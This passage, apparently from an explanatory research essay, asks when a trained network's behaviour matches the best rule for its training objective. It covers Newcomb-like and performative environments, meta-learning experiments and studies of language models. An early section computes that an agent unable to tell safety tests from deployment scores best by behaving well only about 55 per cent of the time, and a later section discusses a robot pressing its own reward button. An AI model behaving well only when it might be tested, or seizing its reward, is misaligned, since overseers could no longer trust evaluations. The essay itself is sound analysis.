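The same paper also constructs problems on which these methods do arbitrarily badly. In one family, the value of a rule x between 0 and 1 is (x^k − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, starting from any x below about 0.79 leads to a rule worth 0.1, although x = 1 is worth 8.1. The benchmark results suggest that such failures are uncommon, but those tests use a separate set of probabilities for each distinguishable situation, and a neural network's shared weights could behave differently.

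Copies of one neural network are in the amnesiac driver's position when a single score depends on several runs that have no access to one another. The proof still applies to a chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations, as long as training scores each conversation separately.

Safety testing can create the relevant kind of forgetting. In one group of the 2026 benchmark problems, a tester runs an agent in simulations that the agent can't distinguish from deployment. Bad behaviour in a test ends the episode with a payoff of 0. In deployment, bad behaviour pays the agent 10 and good behaviour pays 1. Suppose the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with probability 4/5. If x is the agent's probability of behaving well, its expected payoff is

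(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²) × (10 − 9x)

The payoff peaks at about 2.43 when x is about 0.55, compared with 2 for always behaving badly and 1 for always behaving well. An agent that knew it was in deployment would behave badly every time, but the best rule is to behave well more than half the time.

The training method already matters in these problems. A basic policy-gradient method credits every act in a run with the run's payoff, which on average gives the slope of V. Another kind of learner estimates the payoff of each act and nearly always takes the act with the higher estimate. In the original driver problem, this learner can't settle on either act. While it mostly leaves, its rare experiments with continuing earn about 4, so it switches to continuing. Once it mostly continues, leaving averages about 2 and continuing about 1, so it switches back.

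### Environments that react to the policy

The proof still holds when an opponent responds to the policy's moves, because each move's average score already includes the response. It can fail when something in the episode depends on the policy's probabilities themselves, for instance because somebody has predicted them.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects, and it recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what the boxes contain. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the payoff one should expect given that act, and it recommends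 one-boxing.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turned the problem into a training environment. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent one holds 5. Let p now be the policy's probability of one-boxing and F the chance that the opaque box is full. The predictor knows the policy and sets F = p. The policy's average score is

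J = 10F + 5(1−p) = 10p + 5(1−p) = 5 + 5p

Comparing whole policies favours one-boxing, which averages 10 when the policy always does it. Always two-boxing averages 5.

Now take an update that credits only the act and treats F as a fixed feature of the environment. One-boxing pays 10F on average and two-boxing pays 10F + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 whatever F is. Splitting the slope of J into its two sources shows what the update misses:

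dJ/dp = −5 (from the act) + 10 (from the filling of the box) = +5

An ordinary policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by the slope of the log-probability of the act taken. A full box adds 10 to the reward for both acts, so it favors neither, and the update has no term for the effect of a higher p in filling more boxes. The update therefore follows the −5 down to p = 0, and the average score falls from 10 towards 5. Evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered versions of the weights and move towards the ones that score best, would follow the +5 instead, provided each version faces boxes filled according to its own probabilities.

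Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Performative Policy Gradient*. When rewards and transitions depend on the policy, the true gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient plus one term for the change in rewards and another for the change in transitions. In one example, a bank's approval policy gradually changes the average credit score of the people who apply. The threshold that is best for today's applicants is not the best once the bank accounts for its effect on future applicants.

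Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate the reward from each act and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. They considered a learner that keeps experimenting, though ever more rarely, and whose estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose every act is best given that the learner has that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable. The box would nearly always be full, so an occasional experiment with two-boxing would earn 15 instead of 10, and the learner would switch. The box would then nearly always be empty, and the learner would keep two-boxing because it earns 5 while one-boxing earns 0. A learner that stopped experimenting early could keep one-boxing, because it would never observe the reward of 15.

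Some of these learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller picks one of two cities, and Death, who has predicted the traveller's probabilities, waits in one of them. The best rule is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't do that, so it keeps switching between the cities. Learners whose choice probabilities change more smoothly with their estimates did better in an uneven version of the problem, where the best rule is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. They reliably found this rule when the experimenters reduced the randomness slowly enough. Under this rule the two cities are equally good, so it is also ratifiable.

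The paper's main practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which one it is using. The careful days will probably look better, because fewer accidents outweigh the longer journeys. But once many careful cars are on the road and people know that they always give way, other drivers cut in front of them more often, which makes journeys even longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The daily experiment doesn't include these effects of a careful policy, because it measures the value of a careful act while the car's reputation stays fixed.

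Small changes to the Newcomb set-up can reverse the result of training:

| How the predictor fills the box | What the training method credits | Slope in p | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability p | The final act | −5 | Two-boxing |
| With probability p | The whole policy | +5 | One-boxing |
| According to a trial run of the network | The trial act and the final act | +5 | One-boxing |
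| By a guess that matches the final act 90 per cent of the time | The final act | +3 | One-boxing |
| Only if p is at least 0.99 | The whole policy, in small steps from p = 0.5 | −5 | Two-boxing |

When the environment reacts to a trial run of the network, the problem becomes a case of forgetting, because the network runs twice and can't tell which run it is in. One-boxing adds 10 in the trial and subtracts 5 in the real choice, so an update that credits both acts gets the full slope. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) apply the same idea to causal reasoning in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Their agent gives equal credence to being the real chooser and being the predictor's simulation. Even if the agent counts only what its act causes, one-boxing is ahead by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

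Their paper also covers cases where nobody literally runs a simulation. In one example, a twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when the agent cooperates with probability p. She would behave the same way if she ran three simulations of the agent, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Simulations can reproduce only certain polynomials exactly, but they can approximate any continuous dependence, and a method based on slopes covers any differentiable one. In these cases causal reasoning always permits the best policy, but it may also permit worse ones, just as the driver could get stuck at 1.

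The method can fail when the dependence has a jump, as in the table's last row. Below 0.99, a small change in p never affects the box, so the slope is −5 even for a method that measures the whole policy's score. The best rule is p = 0.99, which keeps the box full and averages 10.05, but a learner that starts at 0.5 and takes small steps moves away from it.

The 90 per cent row has a different kind of predictor, whose guess depends on the act the agent actually takes and not just on its probability. One-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 6, and a learner that credits only the final act learns this from its own records. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary decision process, in which the policy matters only through the act taken. This kind of predictor may explain why the results of an early experiment did not match their theorem. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting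 Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners facing Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility.

How an overseer computes the score can matter as much as the update. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on the money the agent actually received, the agent's own way of reasoning determines what it does. If the overseer sees only the choice and estimates the money from that, the overseer's way of reasoning determines it instead. Suppose an overseer gives one-boxing 10 because people who one-box usually find a full box, and gives two-boxing 5 because people who two-box usually don't. Even an update that credits only the act will then teach one-boxing.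 An overseer who reasons that the contents are already settled will teach two-boxing.

A learner can also evaluate policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents one that picks the policy with the best guaranteed result across its set of possible hypotheses. It found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles only problems in which the state doesn't change and the number of outcomes is finite.

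The best rule and the best act can also differ outside thought experiments, when developers deploy a policy, collect data from the world it has changed, and retrain. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy performatively optimal if it scores highest when each policy is scored in the environment it creates. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would score higher in the environment that the first policy creates, with that environment held fixed. In the Newcomb example, always one-boxing is optimal and always two-boxing is stable. If repeated retraining settles, it settles towards a stable policy, which *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as suboptimal.

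The difference can be large. In a small grid world that reacts to the policy, Basu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 18, while a method designed for stability stayed near 0. But their method requires the slope of the environment's response to the policy, and a developer will rarely know how users or other drivers would respond to a policy before anyone deploys it.

Stability can be judged act by act or for the whole policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy locally stable if changing its acts brings no first-order gain in the environment that results from deploying it, weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it. Global stability compares the policy with every alternative in that same environment, so it weights states by how often the alternative would visit them. If developers can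 deploy a random mixture of policies, a simple learning method can get arbitrarily close to local stability, however erratically the environment reacts. Mandal also constructs a case where local stability holds exactly but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount.

### When "a rule was chosen" says more

Describing a policy as a rule adds little for much of today's training. A language model learning to solve maths problems, for example, has the whole question and its own working as input. The checker's score depends on the answer and not on the model's probabilities, and training scores each answer separately. If the network has enough capacity, the best rule is to give each question its best answer. Anyone who explains an odd answer to a training question by saying that the model "follows a rule" should therefore be able to name the missing input or the limit on capacity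 that forced a compromise.

The phrase is useful when the best rule includes acts that nobody would choose for the occasion alone. Going in B is one such act if the input shows that it is B, and so is the tested agent's good behaviour when it is really deployed. To explain these acts, we have to look at the other situations that the same weights had to handle.

Where the environment reacts to the policy, one also has to know the training method before using the phrase. One-boxing is the best rule for J in Bell and colleagues' problem, but a network trained there with ordinary policy gradients will probably two-box, so a forecast based on J alone would predict the wrong choice. The training record should therefore state which parts of an episode depended on the policy's probabilities and whether the update gave credit for that dependence. Suppose a company retrains a recommendation system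 every month on users whose tastes the previous version helped to form, and each round takes those tastes as given. The system will tend towards recommendations that suit the tastes it has helped to form. A different policy might have led to tastes it could serve better, but no monthly update would give it credit for that.

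## Check how close the trained network comes to the best rule

A trained network may not follow the best rule for its training objective, so that rule is only a prediction of what the network does. The network may be too small to express the rule, or training may have stopped early or settled at a local optimum. The cleanest check is to pick a training distribution simple enough that the best policy can be calculated exactly, train a network on fresh tasks from it, and compare the network with that policy.

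### Tests with a known answer

For example, a network might be trained to predict coin tosses. At the start of each episode, a computer picks a new coin's chance of heads, anywhere from 0 to 1, and hides it from the network. Before each of 20 tosses, the network outputs a probability of heads. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up. The weights stay fixed during the episode, so the network can store what it learns about the coin only in its memory of earlier tosses. Researchers call this meta-learning because training produces a system that itself learns.

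After every history, the best rule outputs the probability of heads given that history and the training distribution. Suppose the hidden chances come from a Beta(α, β) distribution, where α and β act like heads and tails counted before the first toss. Then after h heads and t tails

P(next toss is heads) = (α + h) / (α + β + h + t)

This policy is Bayes-optimal: it starts from the training distribution and updates by Bayes' rule. Nothing in the training mentions Bayes' rule. Updating by it is simply what scores highest, a result that Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, trace to a theorem Aitchison proved in 1975. A logarithmic score also gives the network's shortfall an exact form:

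J(best rule) − J(network) = E[ Σ KL(best prediction ‖ network's prediction) ]

The sum runs over the tosses in an episode, so comparing the two sets of predictions measures the lost score directly.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind made this comparison on 14 tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). Ten were prediction tasks with coins, three-sided dice, and numbers from normal or exponential distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, where the policy has to balance trying the less familiar lever against pulling the one that has given more reward so far. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, for 10 million steps on each prediction task and 100 million on each bandit.

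The comparison with the optimum used KL divergence for the prediction tasks. For the bandits it used reward, because several policies can be equally good. After training, the networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimum on both measures. Ten runs from different random starting weights converged on much the same behaviour. The networks were trained on 20-step episodes but stayed close to the optimum in 30-step episodes.

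The team also compared the trained network's internal state with that of an optimal predictor, which for coin flips only needs to store the number of heads and tails so far. The team trained a second network to translate one system's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated memory still produced the right outputs. Translating the trained network's memory into counts worked well, but the reverse was less reliable. They suggest this is because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can put the network in different internal states, and training doesn't penalize this redundancy.

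This internal evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. Two to four dimensions captured 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' memory, but they captured 93 to 98 per cent before any training. Untrained bandit networks also matched the optimal states well, perhaps because a large random network keeps a trace of every input it has received. Reading a trained policy as a rule requires only the behavioural evidence, however.

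Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks whose optimal policies they could compute, which is a significant restriction. When they replaced the memory with a short window of recent observations, performance fell sharply. A window as long as the episode almost restored performance on some tasks but not on others. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, reports that RL², the same kind of method used for the bandit agents, improved slightly on simulated locomotion tasks and then almost stopped learning.

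Training can fall short of the optimum even when the optimum is known. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compared ordinary agents with agents that had extra predictive modules. Both came close to the optimum on the easier tasks. On the hardest version of the Tiger problem, where an agent must avoid a tiger using unreliable observations, only the agents with the extra modules came close. The optimum was the same for both, so how close an agent gets depends on details that aren't part of the reward.

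### The same test on transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which can use any earlier part of their input. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested small transformers on tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. After ten example pairs, the best prediction for a new input gives probability 1/10 to each unused output. Training used 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the network can't have memorized the ones in the test.

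A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats of the exact answer on new inputs. A predictor that ignored the ten pairs and gave every symbol a probability of 1/20 would be 0.69 nats away. On a second task, tracking a hidden state that changes at random, the transformer's divergence was 0.0001 nats. Agarwal and colleagues checked the whole distribution as well as its entropy, since a network can have the right entropy while favouring the wrong answers.

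Architecture mattered a great deal. LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues used, handled the mappings but failed to track the changing state. When the task was to recall the partner of one of 16 stored items, the transformer scored 100 per cent, a newer design called Mamba scored 97.8 per cent, and the LSTM scored 0.5 per cent, which is about chance. So the LSTMs' success in 2020 was partly due to tasks that needed little more than a running tally.

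*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the problem harder by leaving the type of mapping uncertain. Half the sequences used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round at 16. The other half used an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. Two input-output pairs that fit a rotation should raise the probability that the sequence uses one from 50 to 94 per cent, and a third should raise it to 99.5 per cent.

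With ordinary number tokens, a small transformer's entropy was off by 0.12 bits on average. When the experimenters relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied a key, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and enlarging the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters didn't fix it. When they used the same relabelling for every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits. The inference is mathematically the same in all three versions, so a network's closeness to the best rule on one training distribution is poor evidence of its closeness on another, even if the two look equally easy.

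The same paper reports that frontier language models were, by a rough measure, about 55 times less well calibrated on these tasks than the small transformer. But those models weren't trained on this distribution of mappings, so the gap doesn't show how far they are from the best rule for their own training distribution.

Other recent results mostly agree. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found a gap below 0.01 between a transformer and the exact Bayes predictor on 1,000 test prompts, and the gap generally shrank with more training prompts or longer inputs. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) proves that, given enough training tasks, a trained transformer needs close to the minimum possible number of examples. By contrast, *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) constructs tasks on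 which a Mamba-like model has strictly lower error than a transformer. But it uses an idealized transformer that simply fits the examples in its input, so a real one may not have this disadvantage.

### Language models, where nobody can compute the optimum

No one can write down the best possible predictor of internet text, but we can work out from the training problem which inputs a model should handle well, and then test whether it does. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and covered 11 tasks.

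Their derivation starts from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for an input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, only one sentence fits a given coded message. The first factor should therefore be zero for every other sentence, and it shouldn't matter how common the right sentence is. But a network's estimates are never perfect. If its estimate of the first factor favours the right sentence over a near miss by 100 to 1, but the near miss is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text, the product favours the near miss by 10 to 1.

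McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do better when the right output is probable text, and better on tasks that are common in the training data. The probability of the input should matter less, because networks usually generalize to new inputs of a familiar kind. GPT-4's results fit well:

| Task for GPT-4 | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Probable or improbable sentence | 51% or 13% |
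| Reversing a list of words | Probable or improbable result | 97% or 53% |
| Moving misplaced articles | Probable or improbable result | 83% or 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant | 42% or 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text, and a shift of 13 appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of the three common shifts and under 3 per cent with any other. Its mistakes also fit the derivation. It turned "chanted" into the more likely "changed", and it decoded one message with a shift of 10 as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The pattern had exceptions. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, and the probability of the output had no clear effect on how well it formed acronyms.

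In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. On the original datasets it did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but it did worse on the rare ones when the team made the tasks harder. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer task of forming acronyms from second letters than on forming them from first letters, though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9 against 100 per cent).

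Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o at the end of 2024. With an open-ended prompt it decoded English text perfectly at a shift of 3, but got only 80 per cent at 6 and 68 per cent at 9. On nonsense words the scores were 28, 40 and 32 per cent. Improbable output hurt, as predicted, but the common shift had no advantage there. (Each figure rests on 25 texts, so 28 against 40 per cent is only 7 right answers against 10.)

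All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's best models would probably get nearly everything right on the original tasks, especially if they can run code, so a useful rerun would need to use harder versions or count reasoning tokens.

These results support the claim that the weights in the training distribution shape the policy, which is weaker than the claim that the policy is nearly the best one. A perfect predictor would decode improbable sentences as reliably as probable ones, so the experiments help predict where an imperfect network will make errors, but they don't measure how far it is from the best rule. McCoy and colleagues also acknowledge that almost any system that learns from statistics would do better on common tasks.

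### Selecting for score and wanting it

A network can be close to the best rule without pursuing a high score. Alex Turner argues that, in policy-gradient training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the trained network need not pursue reward. Suppose trainers press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active at those moments, which deal with rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but that alone gives it no tendency to press the button, because training has never strengthened a decision to go after it.

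The claim that training selects for score, meaning that it moves the weights towards policies with a higher average score, is separate from the claim that the network wants score. Turner's test for the second claim is whether a system reliably takes reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. If reward and task always go together in training, a network that wants the task and one that wants the reward can have exactly the same J, so evidence that training selects for score can't settle whether the network wants it.

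The coin predictors show how much the claims can differ. They receive the tosses as input but not the score, and counting heads and tails is enough to predict optimally. Bandit agents do receive their rewards as input, but those rewards are evidence about which lever is better, so a good policy would have to track them anyway.

Critics reply that a system with a sophisticated understanding of its situation would get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to finish the task, so training would come to favour that way of choosing. This seems right when training includes cases where the two approaches lead to different actions and the policy sometimes happens to try the one that brings more reward. Turner doubts that the policy will try every such action. Guarantees that a learner reaches the optimal policy typically assume that it tries everything, which a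 real robot could not do without soon destroying itself.

Even if a network looks highly competent, one has to measure how close it comes to the best rule. Suppose the robot averages 98 points for tidying but would have scored 1,000 by pressing the button itself. If it never tried the button in training, it may tidy excellently and still fall 902 points short of the best rule for the applied score. A forecast from the best rule would wrongly predict that the robot presses the button.

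### Almost every policy is best for something

The second objection is that "best for some distribution" is a very weak claim. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem in the 1940s. A policy is dominated if some other policy does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. In the simplest version of the theorem, there are finitely many scenarios and acts, and policies may randomize. Under those conditions, every policy that isn't dominated has the highest average score for some set of weights on the scenarios.

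The earlier choice between going (10 in case A, −20 in case B) and stopping (0 in both) shows how little this rules out. For a policy that treats the cases alike, going is best if A has more than two thirds of the weight, and stopping is best if it has less. At exactly two thirds, every random mixture of the two is also best. So whether the policy goes, stops or mixes the two, an observer can name a distribution that makes it optimal. The theorem excludes only choices like a third act that scores −1 in both cases, which is worse than stopping under any weights. If the observer may also choose the score, even that act can be optimal, since every policy is best under a constant score.

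The reading is therefore testable only if someone fixes the score and the distribution before examining the behaviour. Binz and colleagues make the related point that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so "optimal" has no meaning until one assumes a distribution. They also describe how psychologists state a person's goal and environment, derive the best behaviour, compare it with the data and, if needed, change the assumptions and start again. Each change made after seeing the data brings the psychologists closer to a fit that Wald's theorem nearly guarantees.

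People who study trained networks can take the training distribution from the training record. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) presents a method for estimating which prior a trained transformer has learned. When the training prior is on record, any difference between it and the estimated prior is a real finding about the network.

Without such a record, a fitted prior only summarises the model's answers. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Random strings favour no shift, but each model had its own pattern of preferences. Cheng and colleagues say they don't assume the models use Bayesian inference. Their method would return a prior for almost any pattern of answers, so a good fit is no evidence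 for the rule reading. The reading would gain support if the fitted preferences matched the frequency of each shift in the model's training text, because those frequencies can be counted without looking at the answers.

### What counts as a pass

A network passes if it has low regret on training scenarios and if its policy moves as predicted when the training distribution changes.

An evaluation should report regret for each type of scenario as well as the average. A type with a weight of 0.001 and a regret of 50 adds only 0.05 to the average, so a network can look nearly optimal while doing terribly there. If nobody can compute the optimum, the network's regret is at least the gap between its score and that of any better system with the same inputs. For example, if a specialist network beats a general one by 10 points on tax questions, the general one's regret on those questions is at least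 10. Failing to find a better system doesn't show that the regret is zero. The test scenarios should also be fresh draws from the training distribution, since a network trained on a limited number of tasks may have fitted only those.

The second criterion answers the complete class objection because it requires a prediction before anyone sees the new behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues met it with coin tasks, training a separate network on each of three distributions of coins. Each network approached the optimum for its own distribution. After three heads in a row, the best estimate of the chance of another head is 80 per cent under Beta(1, 1), 87.5 per cent under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 44 per cent under Beta(1, 5). A general habit of expecting more of the same would have produced the same prediction for all three.

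*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) has a good design for running this check on networks that predict video. A rare physical rule always supplies 5 per cent of the training samples, while a common one supplies 5, 20 or 80 per cent. The network then watches a short or a long clip that helps to identify the rule in force. Suppose, for illustration, that the short clip favours the rare rule by 10 to 1 and the long one by 1,000 to 1. The best rule should then give the rare rule these probabilities:

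| Common-to-rare ratio in training | After the short clip | After the long clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 71% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 38% | 98.4% |

A policy that moved to the common rule after short clips would match the best rule, but if it also did so after long clips, it would be giving the training frequencies too much weight. The paper's title says the models favoured their priors. Whether that is a failure depends on how strong the visual evidence was.

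The prediction also has to account for the policy class. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted tasks at controlled frequencies into the pretraining data of OLMo, an open language model, and found that wider models learned the rare tasks that narrower ones did not. Making a task more common may therefore change a narrow network's policy a lot, but changing the mix should barely affect the answers of a network with enough capacity to treat each situation separately. The test has to include predictions of where the policy will stay the same as well as where it will change.

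Retraining a large language model for this check is rarely affordable, but smaller copies trained on different mixes can be used instead. On present evidence, the small networks in the coin and wind-tunnel experiments pass on the tasks where their architecture can express the best rule. For large language models, the cipher results mostly go in the direction we would predict from the training distribution, but the models' regret is unknown. This is enough to forecast which of two familiar tasks such a model will do better on, but not to assume that it will act as the best rule would.

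## Find out whether the rule fits the scenarios seen or the population behind them

Training averages the score over the scenarios it used, and there may be only a few hundred of them. Designers usually care about the larger population those scenarios came from, such as every level a game could generate. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, write these as two separate objectives. For n training scenarios s₁, …, sₙ drawn from a population P, they are

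J_seen(π) = (1/n) × [ score(π, s₁) + … + score(π, sₙ) ]

J_pop(π) = E_{s∼P} [ score(π, s) ]

Training raises J_seen, but a policy can overfit, reaching the highest possible J_seen while still doing badly on J_pop. The coin-predicting networks of Mikulik and colleagues avoided this because every episode used a fresh coin, which made the two objectives effectively the same. When training reuses a limited set of scenarios, one has to check which objective the network's rule suits.

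### Two candidate rules

Suppose the trainers of a coin predictor own only two coins, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that does so 20 per cent of the time. In the population, the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The best prediction of another head then depends on the objective:

| Tosses so far | Best for the two coins | Best for the population |
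|---|---|---|
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 80% | 75% |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 76% | 58% |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 80% | 60% |

The rule in the middle column works out which of the two coins is being tossed and then predicts that coin's known chance of heads. On the training coins it beats the other rule because it needs fewer tosses to get close to the right answer. But if a new coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads, this rule will keep predicting 80 per cent however many times the coin is tossed.

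Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the two rules the memorizing predictor, M, and the generalizing predictor, G. Both update by Bayes' rule. M starts from a prior that covers only the n training tasks:

M(next | context) = Σᵢ P(task i | context) × P(next | task i, context)

G has the same form, but its prior covers the whole population of tasks. M memorizes tasks, not sequences, so it predicts new tosses of a familiar coin very well. M is also the best rule for J_seen, so a network that follows G does worse on its own training objective than one that follows M.

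The team trained small transformers in three settings. In the first, the network saw balls drawn from an urn and predicted the next colour. In the second, it saw input-output pairs from a noisy linear function and predicted the output for a new input. In the third, it saw a list of noisy items with labels and had to label a noisy copy of one of them. It could do this by finding the item in the list or by recalling it from training. In each setting, the team varied the number of distinct tasks and the length of training.

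The networks' outputs were mostly close to M or to G. They followed M when there were few tasks and G when there were many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they came close to G early in training and then drifted towards M. A network that handles new tasks well at one checkpoint can therefore lose that ability later, while its training score is still improving.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the drift as a trade-off. M fits the training tasks better, but it has to store all of them, so its description grows with their number. G's description stays short. If a network favours simple rules at first and gives more weight to fit as evidence accumulates, it will start near G and move towards M. In their formula, the log-odds of M over G after T training steps are

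η = γ T^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the amount by which M's average loss on the training tasks is lower than G's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data for each one and taking the smallest file size. The constants α, β and γ depend on the setting and the network. The predicted output is a mixture:

output = w × M + (1 − w) × G, where w = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

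With invented values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and 20 for the whole complexity term, M and G have equal weight when 0.1 × √T = 20, which is at 40,000 steps. The weight shifts quickly around this crossing, with M rising from 6 per cent at 30,000 steps to 91 per cent at 50,000. If more tasks double the complexity term and halve ΔL, the crossing moves to 640,000 steps, 16 times as many. In the experiments, the time to the crossing also grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observed crossings departed from the predicted curve.

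The formula predicts the networks' outputs very well. The team fitted its three constants on some combinations of task number and training length and tested the fitted formula on others. They repeated this for different network widths, input lengths and task sizes. On average the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the regression outputs, agreed with 92 per cent of the classification outputs, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn predictions. Wider networks memorized more and had a smaller fitted β, which corresponds to a weaker penalty on complexity.

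This is strong evidence about a narrow case. The constants come from already trained networks, so the formula can't be used to predict how a new architecture will behave before it is trained. The fit also covers only sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave predictions for new tasks to later work. In all three settings, they could write down both candidate rules before they started.

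### How many tasks are enough

An earlier experiment suggested that with enough tasks the drift towards memorizing never happens. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear functions of eight variables. Each sequence gave up to 16 noisy examples of one function. G is ridge regression, which fits a linear function while keeping its coefficients small. M is an average of the training functions, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far.

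When trained on up to about 64 functions, the network matched M, doing as well as possible on functions seen in training and poorly on new ones. With more training functions, it moved towards ridge regression. Its training loss was then slightly worse than M's, but it did much better on new functions than M would have.

The team then gave the network more sequences per function without adding functions. With 16,384 functions or fewer, this moved the network towards M, as one would expect. With 32,768 or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression instead. The threshold was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, and didn't change when the team trained that network four times as long. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, also lowered the threshold but made performance worse.

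Wurgaft and colleagues found a different result above the threshold. In their urn setting, networks trained on many tasks still moved towards M, but very slowly. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the two results. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it, and compared the networks with four candidate rules. Two rules memorized the training chains and two generalized, and each pair included a cruder rule that ignored the order of the symbols.

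They found one threshold at about 94 chains and evidence of another at about 7,000. With fewer than 94 chains, the network memorized without generalizing first. Between the thresholds, it generalized for a while and then memorized. Above 7,000, they expect it to generalize however long training lasts, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve that many chains.

The lower threshold depends on which of two circuits inside the network starts to predict well first, because that circuit suppresses the other. When the team slowed the generalizing circuit's learning, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold is less certain because they extrapolated it from the time networks took to start memorizing. A second estimate, from the share of chains memorized, gave about 5,000.

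### When a new level calls for hedging

In reinforcement learning, the best rule for the population may include behaviour that the training scenarios never require. Zisselman and colleagues trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. The policy could bump into walls, work out from its own movements which of the 128 mazes it was in, and then follow the route it had learned. It reached the goal in 85 per cent of training episodes. In new mazes it did about as well as a random policy, since it had not learned a route for them.

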